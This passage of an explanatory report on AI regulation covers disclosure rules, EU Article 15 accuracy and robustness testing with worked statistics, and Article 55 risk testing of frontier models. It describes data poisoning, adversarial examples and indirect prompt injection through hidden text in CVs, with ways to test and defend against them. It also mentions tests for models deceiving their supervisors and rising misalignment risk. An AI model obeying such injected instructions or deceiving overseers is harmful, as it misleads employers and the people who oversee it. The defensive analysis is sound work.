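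Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

The European arrangement almost reverses California's, giving officials much more information than the public. The AI Office receives an unredacted framework and a detailed report on each model with systemic risk, but signatories of the Code of Practice have to publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Europeans, unlike Californians, therefore cannot count on seeing any account of a new frontier model's dangers.

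### What developers disclose in practice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose about their main model, from its training data to its effects after release. In the first edition, in 2023, the best of ten companies scored 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reported that the average score rose to 58 in 2024 but fell to 40 in the latest edition.

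Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers replaced some indicators with more demanding ones and added companies that disclose little, such as xAI. The averages therefore do not measure how much any one company changed.

Companies differ widely in how much they disclose. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each and shared no information about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that the four in this group earned about five times as many points on average as the other nine for disclosing how they build their models. Business customers can refuse to buy products that lack adequate documentation, which probably explains much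 of the gap.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for the largest developers, and they ranked in the middle. The index suggests that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

The scores depend partly on whether companies cooperated. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* explains that seven companies submitted their own reports, while the researchers compiled the other six, including Anthropic's. The index covers models that have since been replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, and it appeared before SB 53 took effect, so it is best read as a baseline for judging the new laws.

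Those laws would fill only some of the gaps. Companies disclosed the least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. The European summary makes some information about training data public, but the figures on computing power and energy go only to authorities. SB 53 concentrates on catastrophic risk, and none of these laws requires a developer to publish, for example, how its model affects jobs or schools.

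### Objections to disclosure

Developers object that detailed disclosure reveals valuable secrets to competitors. This concern is reasonable for training methods and data, which can cost a great deal to develop. The laws partly address it by requiring developers to give exact figures to regulators but only ranges or summaries to everyone else. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the index and stay in business, though IBM has less to lose than OpenAI or Google because it does not compete to build the most capable models.

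Security is a stronger reason for withholding some details. A full account of how a model helped testers plan a cyberattack, or of the filter that now blocks such requests, could help an attacker. SB 53's redaction rule deals with this sensibly, but it lets the company decide what to remove. Readers see only the company's description of the missing passage, so they cannot tell whether publishing it would have helped an attacker or just embarrassed the company.

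A journalist, trade union or rival company needs to read a framework only once to publicise a problem in it, so these documents can be useful even if, as critics also complain, hardly anyone reads them. Most job applicants probably don't. Notices meant for everyone have to be understood at a glance. When researchers tested the EU's optional icons for AI content in several countries, people noticed and understood the icons significantly better if they included a word such as "modified", according to Freshfields. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge pointed to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know that AI made the content, as Uuk reported.

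The most serious objection is that outsiders often cannot check what a company publishes about itself. Readers can spot a contradiction if a framework promises outside testing before every release and the report on a new model names no outside tester. But they usually cannot repeat a test that produced a flattering result, especially on a version that the company uses only internally. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This should deter outright lies, but it does less about tests that a company designs badly or chooses not to run.

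## Accuracy and robustness requirements for high-risk systems

Article 15 of the AI Act sets no minimum scores for accuracy or robustness, so each provider of a high-risk system has to decide what to measure and which results are good enough.

### What Article 15 requires

Besides reaching an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, a high-risk system must perform consistently in all three throughout its life, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. In machine learning, accuracy normally means the share of answers that are correct. The Act uses the word more broadly, for how well a system does its intended task, as Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*

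On robustness, the article requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, especially those caused by interaction with people or other systems. It suggests backups and fail-safe plans. For example, if the CV tool cannot extract text from a file, it could pass the application to a recruiter instead of scoring an empty page.

"As resilient as possible" is stricter than "an appropriate level". Suppose the seller could halve the effect of trivial edits by scoring every CV five times and averaging the results, at five times the cost. On a literal reading of "as resilient as possible", the seller has to do it. An "appropriate" level would let the seller weigh the benefit against the cost. The article does not explain how to reconcile the two phrases.

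Systems that keep learning after release must also avoid feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose the CV tool learns from the careers of people the bank hired on its advice. In the first year the bank hires 30 people with Spanish degrees and 20 equally good people with foreign ones, and half of each group do well. The tool now has 15 successful examples with Spanish degrees and 10 with foreign ones. If it learns from these totals instead of the success rates, it will favour Spanish degrees more strongly the next year, and the data will become more lopsided. The bank could weaken the loop by interviewing a few low-ranked applicants at random, since otherwise the tool has no data on how they would have done. The rule may not cover a tool that the seller retrains once a year and releases as a new version, although the same loop can develop.

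The cybersecurity paragraph requires systems to resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to change how the system works. It names five problems that providers must address where appropriate:

- **Data poisoning:** an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data, such as invented records of successful hires from one college.
- **Model poisoning:** an attacker tampers with a ready-made component, such as a language model that the seller downloads.
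- **Adversarial examples, or model evasion:** an attacker designs an input to cause a mistake.
- **Confidentiality attacks:** an attacker extracts secrets, such as details of past applicants.
- **Model flaws:** the model has a weakness in its design or configuration that attackers can exploit.

### Errors and attacks

In the Act, robustness concerns unintended problems and cybersecurity concerns attacks. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both, as Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) show in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. They call it natural robustness when the disturbance arises by itself, as with a blurred photo, and adversarial robustness when someone designs it to mislead the model. Some legal writers also depart from the Act's usage. In its discussion of Article 15, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses "robustness" for a system's ability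 to work as intended when people deliberately try to get around its safeguards.

The same weakness can cause both kinds of failure. If an unusual accent in a surname makes the CV tool misread the next line, one applicant may lose 300 places by accident, and another may learn to use the accent to hide a gap in employment. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, therefore treats adversarial examples as a robustness problem, describing them as signs of model weaknesses that matter even without an attack.

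Errors and attacks still need separate testing methods. To test for errors, the seller should collect mistakes that applicants and scanners actually make, apply them at realistic rates and report how much they worsen the ranking on average. To test for attacks, it should search for the worst input an attacker could find, however rare. The seller should enter a failure from either test in both parts of its records, because fixing it may help with both duties.

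Some behaviour fits neither category neatly. An applicant who copies every keyword from the job advertisement into a CV does so deliberately, so this is not an error. But applicants are allowed to submit CVs and choose the wording, so it is doubtful that the applicant is an "unauthorised" third party. The seller would still be wise to test for keyword stuffing.

The *Guideline* also separates inputs that a system should handle from those it should refuse. The CV tool should handle a spelling mistake but send a CV in an unsupported language to a person. The seller has to assign inputs to these groups before testing, because otherwise it could relabel a failure as a correct refusal.

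### Measuring accuracy and robustness

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues argue in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) that "robust" means little until the provider specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable and which disturbances it should withstand. They compare two medical studies that used the same broad type of neural network to detect disease in images but needed different tests, neither of which could replace the other. In one, researchers looking for kidney cancer in tissue slides ran six kinds of attack at three strengths each. In the other, researchers looking for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays trained their network on images from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones.

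Suppose an app classifies photos of moles as melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or harmless. Its developer tests it on 1,000 photos that doctors have correctly diagnosed, and the app gets 950 right.

**Accuracy.** The measured accuracy, p, is 95%. Because another 1,000 photos would give a slightly different result, the developer should add a confidence interval. The usual approximation for a 95% interval with n photos is:

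p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.95 ± 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05/1,000) = 95% ± 1.4 points

With 100 photos, the margin would be 4.3 points. The formula assumes the photos are a random sample of those the app will receive in use. A thousand sharp photos from one clinic would give the same narrow interval, but it would be little evidence of how the app performs on photos people take at home.

**Accuracy under random corruption.** The developer now blurs the same photos at random, as an unsteady hand would, and the app gets 870 right, so its accuracy falls by 8 points to 87%. This drop also has a margin of error, which depends on how many answers changed. If 90 answers went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, the margin is about 1.9 points.

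**Adversarial robustness.** A prediction for a photo x is robust within a distance e if it stays the same for *every* photo within that distance:

f(x′) = f(x) for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ e

Here f is the app, and ‖x′ − x‖ measures how far the altered photo is from the original. Testers usually run a program that searches for a small change to each photo that alters the app's answer. If the program succeeds on 400 of the 950 photos that the app classified correctly, the app is both correct and robust on at most 550 of the 1,000, or 55%. The true figure could be lower, because a better search might find such changes for more photos.

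**Certified radius.** For some systems, a developer can calculate a distance within which no attack can succeed. One method, randomised smoothing, works as follows:

1. The developer makes many copies of a photo and adds random noise to each. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s.
2. The app classifies every copy. The share of copies with the most common answer is pA, and the share with the next most common is pB.
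3. The app gives the most common answer as its final one.

That answer cannot change for any alteration smaller than the radius R:

R = (s/2) × (q(pA) − q(pB))

The function q is the inverse of the normal distribution. For example, q(0.9) is about 1.28 because 90% of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1:

R = 0.25 × (1.28 − (−1.28)) ≈ 0.64

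The formula comes from the worst case. Moving the photo by a distance d can lower q(pA) and raise q(pB) by at most d/s each. The two become equal when d = R, and each answer is then given for half the copies. The developer can only estimate the shares from a limited number of copies, so it should use a cautious value for each. The guarantee then holds with high probability.

A radius of 0.64 allows only small changes to a photo. A photo of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel consists of 150,528 numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker would reach the radius by changing one number by 0.64, or all of them by about 0.0017, which is less than half of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Rotating the photo by a few degrees usually changes it by much more than that. The certificate also applies only to that one photo, and the answer it protects may be wrong.

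### Which results are appropriate

The developer now has three results: an accuracy of 95%, a loss of 8 points from blur, and a radius of 0.64 for one photo. Article 15 does not settle whether any of these is appropriate. The developer must state the accuracy figure in the instructions and explain its choice of metrics in the technical file, but neither duty sets a minimum. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found early in 2026 that it was still uncertain whether anyone was developing them.

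The requirements can also conflict. Suppose the developer retrains the app on blurred photos, which raises its accuracy on blurred photos from 87% to 90% but lowers its accuracy on sharp ones from 95% to 93%. The new version is more accurate overall only if more than 40% of real photos are blurred. In a clinic with good cameras, the old version would be more accurate and the new one more robust. A developer can defend either choice if it knows how people will use the app, but the article does not specify which to choose.

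A small loss of accuracy on corrupted inputs can also be misleading. A useless app that answers "harmless" to everything loses no accuracy when photos are blurred.

### The choices behind an accuracy figure

A skin-cancer app that never warns anybody could still score high on accuracy, because melanoma is rare. If only 50 of 1,000 photos show a melanoma, the app gets the other 950 right and scores 95%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a real skin-cancer app whose maker claimed 99.8% accuracy, and point out that a system that never detects melanoma could get a similar score across the general population. They identify four choices that determine what an accuracy figure means: the metrics, the balance between them, how the developer measures them and the threshold for passing.

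Three invented apps show how much depends on the metric:

| | Balanced app | Cautious app | App that never warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, out of 50 | 45 | 49 | 0 |
| Harmless moles cleared, out of 950 | 905 | 851 | 950 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Recall (share of melanomas found) | 90% | 98% | 0% |
| Precision (share of warnings that are correct) | 50% | 33% | No warnings |

The cautious app is less accurate than the app that never warns, but patients would prefer it. Compared with the balanced app, the cautious app finds four more melanomas but sends 54 more people for an unnecessary examination, so it is the better choice only if missing a melanoma is more than 13.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Testing cannot determine the right multiple, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can put a death and a wasted appointment on the same scale.

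Developers often combine metrics into one score, such as the F-score, which merges precision and recall. This makes it easier to set a pass mark, but it hides the judgement about which error matters more. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest reporting each metric separately. The developer still has to judge where to set the threshold for each one, but an official can see that judgement.

If several photos come from the same patient, the developer should use them all for training or all for testing. Otherwise the app may do well on the test partly because it was trained on photos of that person's skin. The test should also include photos from different cameras, and both easy and difficult cases.

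Annex IV requires accuracy figures for the specific groups on which a provider intends to use its system. These need far more data than an overall figure. For example, a developer might test a melanoma detection app on 1,000 photos, 50 of which show melanomas. Dividing the photos by two sexes, four skin tones and five age bands makes 40 groups, with an average of 1.25 melanomas in each. The developer could report excellent accuracy for women and for people with dark skin even if the app misses most melanomas in women with dark skin. It could collect more cases from the smallest groups, or state that it does not know how the app performs on them.

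The threshold depends on what the app replaces. If a hospital uses it instead of a dermatologist's yearly check, the app should probably do better than dermatologists. If people use it in addition to visiting their family doctor, a lower level may be enough. Even a comparison with humans requires choosing between the average doctor and the best one. For a task nobody has done before, the developer has to judge directly how much harm is acceptable.

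Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform metrics and thresholds cannot work across such varied uses, and that developers should document their choices carefully. Their argument is convincing against a single figure for hiring tools, border checks and medical apps, but weaker against a minimum for one use, such as a melanoma app that replaces dermatologists. Without such a minimum, a company that profits from an early release sets its own threshold, and an official has to challenge it with less data and less access to the system than the company has.

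### What the standards add

The main international standards on robustness are the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which covers neural networks. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), gives an overview. Tamponi and colleagues summarise its three approaches:

- **Statistical methods** measure how far performance drops on altered data, like the test with blurred photos.
- **Formal methods** prove mathematically that a property holds, but depend on restrictive assumptions.
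- **Empirical methods** rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement.

Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), covers the second approach, explaining how to select, apply and manage formal methods, according to the scope listed in CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*. ISO and IEC have also circulated a draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, on statistical methods, which can explore a wide range of inputs and support the other approaches. A developer can use the series to choose a type of test, but still has to decide which disturbances to include and how large a loss to accept.

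The European draft prEN 18229-2 originally covered accuracy and robustness but now covers transparency. In January 2026, *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), still gave the original scope, with high-level requirements for all sectors and a method for adapting them to particular uses. The committee has since split accuracy and robustness into separate parts. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entries for Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness, both give 4 August 2026 as the start of the German projects. DIN still lists Part 2 under its old title. AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, referred companies to the old draft in its non-binding robustness guide.

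DIN lists no draft of either new part. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 4 will contain requirements and guidance on accuracy for any sector. If a robustness standard moves at the pace of the cybersecurity draft and of the Commission's review of EN 18286, it would have to reach the enquiry stage by about the end of December 2026 to be ready when the duty starts for hiring tools.

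More specialised standards may help with accuracy. Portail Qualité lists drafts on evaluating language-processing systems, on computer vision, and on measuring performance in classification and recommendation. The JRC wants the European texts to set a small number of requirements for all sectors, with additions where necessary. Tamponi and colleagues think robustness varies too much for that. They propose general standards linked to specific ones for each field, along with a shared library of tests that providers could update as new problems appear. Their proposal would give the seller of the CV tool much more practical help, but a committee that is already late would have to write many more documents.

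The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, is the most advanced. CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* lists the contents of the May 2026 version. For each of the five problems in Article 15, the draft sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack. A chapter on testing covers red-team exercises, in which testers act as attackers, and resistance to poisoned data, adversarial attacks and leaks of confidential information. It requires assumptions about what the attacker knows and has a section on acceptance criteria. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another and justify it in the technical file.

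NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning classifies them by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Testers can use it to check a list of attacks for gaps. Under the "Measure" function of NIST's risk framework, organisations should show that a system is valid and reliable, test it in conditions similar to actual use, and document how far the results apply beyond those conditions. They should also evaluate its security and resilience.

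### Failures outside the tests

A system can pass every test on a developer's list and still fail on something that nobody listed. Testing it on blurred photos, for example, gives no upper limit on errors caused by a tattoo, a new phone camera or a reflective skin cream. Making the blur test ten times larger only gives a more precise estimate of the effect of blur.

Random tests are particularly poor at predicting whether attacks will succeed. Suppose one in 10,000 possible edits to a CV makes a screening system rank an unqualified applicant at the top. A seller that tries 1,000 random edits has a 90% chance of finding none that work. An attacker who can try 30,000 has a 95% chance of finding at least one, and can then sell it to other applicants.

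A certificate solves this problem within its radius, because it covers every change up to that size. But attacks and ordinary accidents can fall outside the radius. Nolte and colleagues warn that providers cannot foresee every attack, and the European cybersecurity draft also says it cannot guarantee protection against all of them.

Developers can learn about some problems they did not foresee. For example, they can improve a photo app using blurred and poorly lit images, and keep photos from an unfamiliar camera for the final test. If accuracy falls sharply on those photos, the improvements probably helped only with the problems the developers already knew about. They can also hire testers who have not seen the list of known problems. Neither method gives a firm limit on failures, so the provider also has to monitor the system in use, where conditions may drift from those in the tests.

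### Language models

Most of these methods are harder to apply to systems built on a language model. Tamponi and colleagues found that existing and planned robustness standards left generative and general-purpose models largely uncovered. The European cybersecurity draft's section on threats to generative models is only about a page long.

A language model may give different answers to the same question. In the seller's first robustness test, trivial edits removed 6 of 50 candidates from the shortlist. Suppose the seller now ranks the unedited applications twice and 4 of the 50 change. Most of the instability would then be unrelated to the edits. The seller should always run this comparison first, because correcting how the tool handles spelling mistakes would not fix random scoring.

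Distance between inputs is also harder to measure for text than for images. A developer can compare two photos pixel by pixel, but a small change to a text can reverse its meaning. "Has a driving licence" and "has no driving licence" differ by one word, while two accurate translations of the same CV may share very few. Testers can count changes to characters, words or sentences, and some researchers define a safe radius in terms of word substitutions, but none of these counts reliably measures how much the meaning has changed. A tester therefore has to check that an edit should leave the score unchanged, which often requires a person to read it.

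Certificates are also expensive. If scoring a CV costs one cent, certifying its score with 1,000 altered copies costs €10. A developer could add noise to the numbers the model uses to represent words, but a recruiter could not tell from a radius measured in those numbers which changes to a CV are safe.

Unlike the mole app, language models can also be attacked through the text they read, because they may treat it as instructions. The European draft calls this direct prompt injection when the attacker types the instructions into the system, and indirect prompt injection when they are hidden in a document or web page that the system reads later. An instruction hidden in a CV is an indirect prompt injection.

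The seller could test for this by taking 200 CVs from well below the cut-off, adding a hidden instruction to one CV at a time, and counting how many reach the shortlist. If none do, the true success rate of that instruction on similar CVs is probably below about 1.5%. But other applicants may word the instruction differently, so testers should vary the wording and preferably, like real attackers, try something new when an attempt fails.

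Defences around the model may be more dependable than trying to make it ignore every trick. The JRC recommends setting security goals mainly for the whole system when protection inside a component can't be expected to work perfectly. The CV tool could discard any text that a human reader would not see, and recruiters could read every shortlisted CV. Testing only the rented model would not show how much these measures help. A developer's tests for large-scale dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, would not show whether the model ranks CVs consistently.

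*Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposes documenting robustness in an assurance case. The developer breaks the claim that a system resists attacks into smaller claims about each defence and attaches evidence to each. For a CV-screening tool, one claim might be that the software removes hidden text, supported by test results for white lettering, tiny fonts and text behind images. If an applicant gets an instruction past the software in the file's metadata, the developer can see which claim has failed and which tests to repeat. The method organises the evidence well, but someone still has to decide how much is enough.

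## Risk testing of general-purpose models

The seller of the CV tool can test its ranking because it knows what the ranking is for, but the developer of the underlying language model has no such purpose to test against. Customers may use the model to rank CVs, write software or tutor children, and a score on one of these tasks is a poor guide to performance on the others. The AI Act therefore sets no accuracy requirement for general-purpose models, but it requires the developers of the most capable ones to look for ways their models could cause large-scale harm.

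Developers test for dangerous capabilities, such as finding unknown security flaws, and for harmful tendencies, such as deceiving the people who supervise the model. They also test whether the model's safeguards hold. A model may be able to help someone make a weapon but refuse, so developers need results with the safeguards on and off. A high score on a hacking test may mean that a language model needs more protection before release, whereas good test results bring a hiring tool closer to release.

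### The duty in Article 55

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Developers must also carry out and document adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, release or use. Recital 114 adds that evaluation is particularly necessary before a model's first release, and that testing can be internal or independent. Under the statute alone, a developer therefore has a good argument for doing all the testing itself.

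Legislators called for standardised protocols for evaluating general-purpose models before any existed. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) found that there were no standards to promote the quality of these evaluations. For now, most of the detail on how to conduct them comes from the Code of Practice.

### From identifying a risk to deciding on release

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for models with systemic risk, sets out a procedure that signatories must complete before release:

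1. **Identify the risks.** Every signatory must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as risks to privacy or critical infrastructure, and write scenarios of how each harm could come about.
2. **Analyse them.** The developer gathers outside information, such as incident records and expert interviews, and evaluates the model. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to find behaviour that nobody expected. The developer then estimates the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words such as "moderate".
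3. **Compare the results with risk tiers.** The developer has already defined these tiers in its Safety and Security Framework. They must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The comparison must include a safety margin, because the tests may have missed something or the safeguards may fail.
4. **Decide.** The developer may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and then start again from the first step.

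Reaching a high tier does not necessarily prevent a model's release. The developer can argue that its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable, so the tests of those safeguards are very important.

During development, signatories also run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, for example after a certain amount of training. After release, they must repeat the full procedure if something seriously weakens the case for having released the model. This could be further training, access to new tools, a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, or a better method of testing. If the developer is making such a change to the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version.

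Safeguards can change after release too. In August 2026 Anthropic reduced the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% because too many were false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The model still refused dual-use work in fields such as virology. Under the Code, a change like this requires a new assessment only if it materially undermines the reasons for considering the risk acceptable, and the company is the first to judge whether it does.

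### How hard the testers must try

If a test finds no danger, the model may be harmless or the testers may not have tried hard enough. The Code therefore requires evaluations to have three qualities that Paskov and colleagues proposed in 2024. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test itself, for instance because the sample was large enough and the answers were not in the training data. External validity means the result is a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means others can repeat the test and get consistent results.

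The Code also requires thorough "elicitation", or drawing out the most a model can do. Testers must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in each scenario, and give the model the tools it is likely to have in real use. They may need to let it work for longer, write better prompts or train it further. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) compared eight developers' practices with this rule and noted that in some published biology results, a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded.

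That choice can change a result considerably. If a model solves a task in 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is:

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

The higher figure is more realistic for hacking, where an attacker can see at once whether an attempt has worked, than for tasks where a user cannot tell the one correct answer from the four wrong ones.

The Code requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk being tested. Suitable qualifications include a doctorate or three years of relevant work. Teams need enough computing power, staff and access to the model, including a version with as few safeguards as possible. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

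The more a developer's release decision relies on safeguards, the more thoroughly it must test them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one model sold under two names. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in these fields can apply for Mythos. The case for releasing Fable depends heavily on its safeguards withstanding determined users, while the case for releasing Mythos depends in large part on how well Anthropic checks applicants.

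### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

Signatories must also have independent external evaluators assess the model. The Code defines these as people or organisations with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. This is stricter than Recital 114, but it is hard to apply to evaluators whom developers pay or who need developers' goodwill for access. The AI Office is therefore developing a system to score evaluators' qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Their feedback was mostly positive, but they suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence.

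A developer can do without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then explain the lack of outside testing in its Model Report and treat it as an additional source of uncertainty. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of qualified evaluators as very small, so this exception could matter in practice.

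The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared or have passed the full procedure. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, called this clause "pretty broad ranging".

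The exception saves scarce evaluators for the models that most need them, but its value depends on the assessment of the reference model. In July, Anthropic made a similar comparison in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, reasoning that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose alignment risk (the risk that the model itself pursues harmful aims) it had assessed as very low. By September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, citing recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. A low risk may still be acceptable, but if a reference model loses its status under the Code, the developer has up to six months to find another or carry out the assessments it skipped.

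### A model near a biological threshold

The September assessment accompanied Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers help with developing novel ones. The company judged that the new models had reached CB-1 but fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

Under the Code, a signatory whose model has reached a risk tier must have safeguards suitable for that tier and show that its safety margin covers the uncertainty about the next tier. If it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon be unacceptable, it must act before proceeding, even though the model has not yet reached that point. Outside evaluators must test for the biological risk unless an exception applies.

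California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. But the law mostly requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, and it sets no maximum level of risk that the framework may allow. New York and Illinois take much the same approach, but Illinois also requires yearly outside audits.

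NIST's Generative AI Profile, a voluntary supplement to its AI Risk Management Framework, lists twelve risks, including that a model could help someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It recommends testing models before release, including by red teams, and warns that a good score on an exam written for humans does not guarantee that a model is reliable in that field. It does not specify what level of biological capability would be unacceptable.

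| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | NIST's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | The developer, which must justify it to the AI Office | The developer, which must publish its approach | The organisation, if it wants one |
| Outside testing | Required, with two exceptions | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far it used outsiders | Suggested |
| If the model crosses the threshold | No release unless the developer judges the remaining risk acceptable | The developer does what its framework promises | The organisation decides |
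| Possible penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching Article 55 | Up to $1 million per violation | None |

A company can meet the European and Californian rules with largely the same document. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the Code but also on SB 53. The European rules affect the testing itself more, because a company could commit to much less in a Californian framework and still comply with the law.

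### What two tests in 2026 established

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions so that testers could see what the model itself could do. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a version representative of the planned release scored higher than any earlier model on three of four knowledge benchmarks. It also did very well on longer practical tasks, such as reproducing published biological AI tools and designing proteins.

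This is good evidence from outside the company that the model's biological abilities had grown. It is much weaker evidence of how many more people could cause a disaster with the model's help, since they would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. The test also could not measure what an ordinary user would get, because the filters were off.

An uplift trial comes closer to measuring a model's effect on people. Researchers randomly divide participants into two groups, give one group the model, and compare how well each group does on a safe substitute for the dangerous task. Anthropic's biology tests of Claude Mythos Preview included two such trials and red teaming by experts.

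Small trials can easily be inconclusive. Suppose 6 of 20 people complete a task with the model and 3 of another 20 complete it without the model. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 25 points. The model might therefore have lowered the success rate by 10 points or raised it by 40. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the margin would shrink to about 8 points, and the researchers could be fairly confident that the model helped. But recruiting 400 suitable people for each new model would be slow and expensive.

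OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra produced a clearer result. OpenAI classes a model's hacking ability as Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because a model may have seen public tests during training, OpenAI also built an internal test from recently disclosed, severe flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. It could not have memorised these from its training data, so they are much stronger evidence of its ability than the perfect score. OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the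 Critical level and released it in September with stronger protections against harmful hacking, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

A single success can prove that a model has an ability, but a model that fails a test may still have it. Good behaviour in tests also does not prove that safeguards will always work. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in Astra's system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

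### Thresholds that developers set themselves

Developers have an interest in setting thresholds that their next model will not cross. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, and that companies' definitions are hard to compare. Developers also decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing.

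Companies can also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research. A few weeks later, the company judged that Fable 5.1 did not reach the CB-2 threshold. A revision can make a threshold stricter or more precise, and science gives companies good reasons to make changes. But outsiders have to compare the old and new wording to tell whether a model passed because it was safe enough or because the threshold had changed.

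There is also evidence that companies apply their thresholds cautiously. In 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High biological capability and applied the corresponding safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Developers also know more about their models than regulators do, and a numerical threshold written into law could be out of date within a year.

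These are good reasons to involve developers in setting thresholds, but weaker reasons to let each company choose its own. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy, which would make companies' choices visible without dictating them. The Code already provides some visibility, since signatories must justify their criteria to the AI Office and keep records of key decisions. A shared taxonomy would make unusually weak thresholds easier to spot, but the AI Office would still have to persuade or compel companies to change them.

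### Tests that wear out

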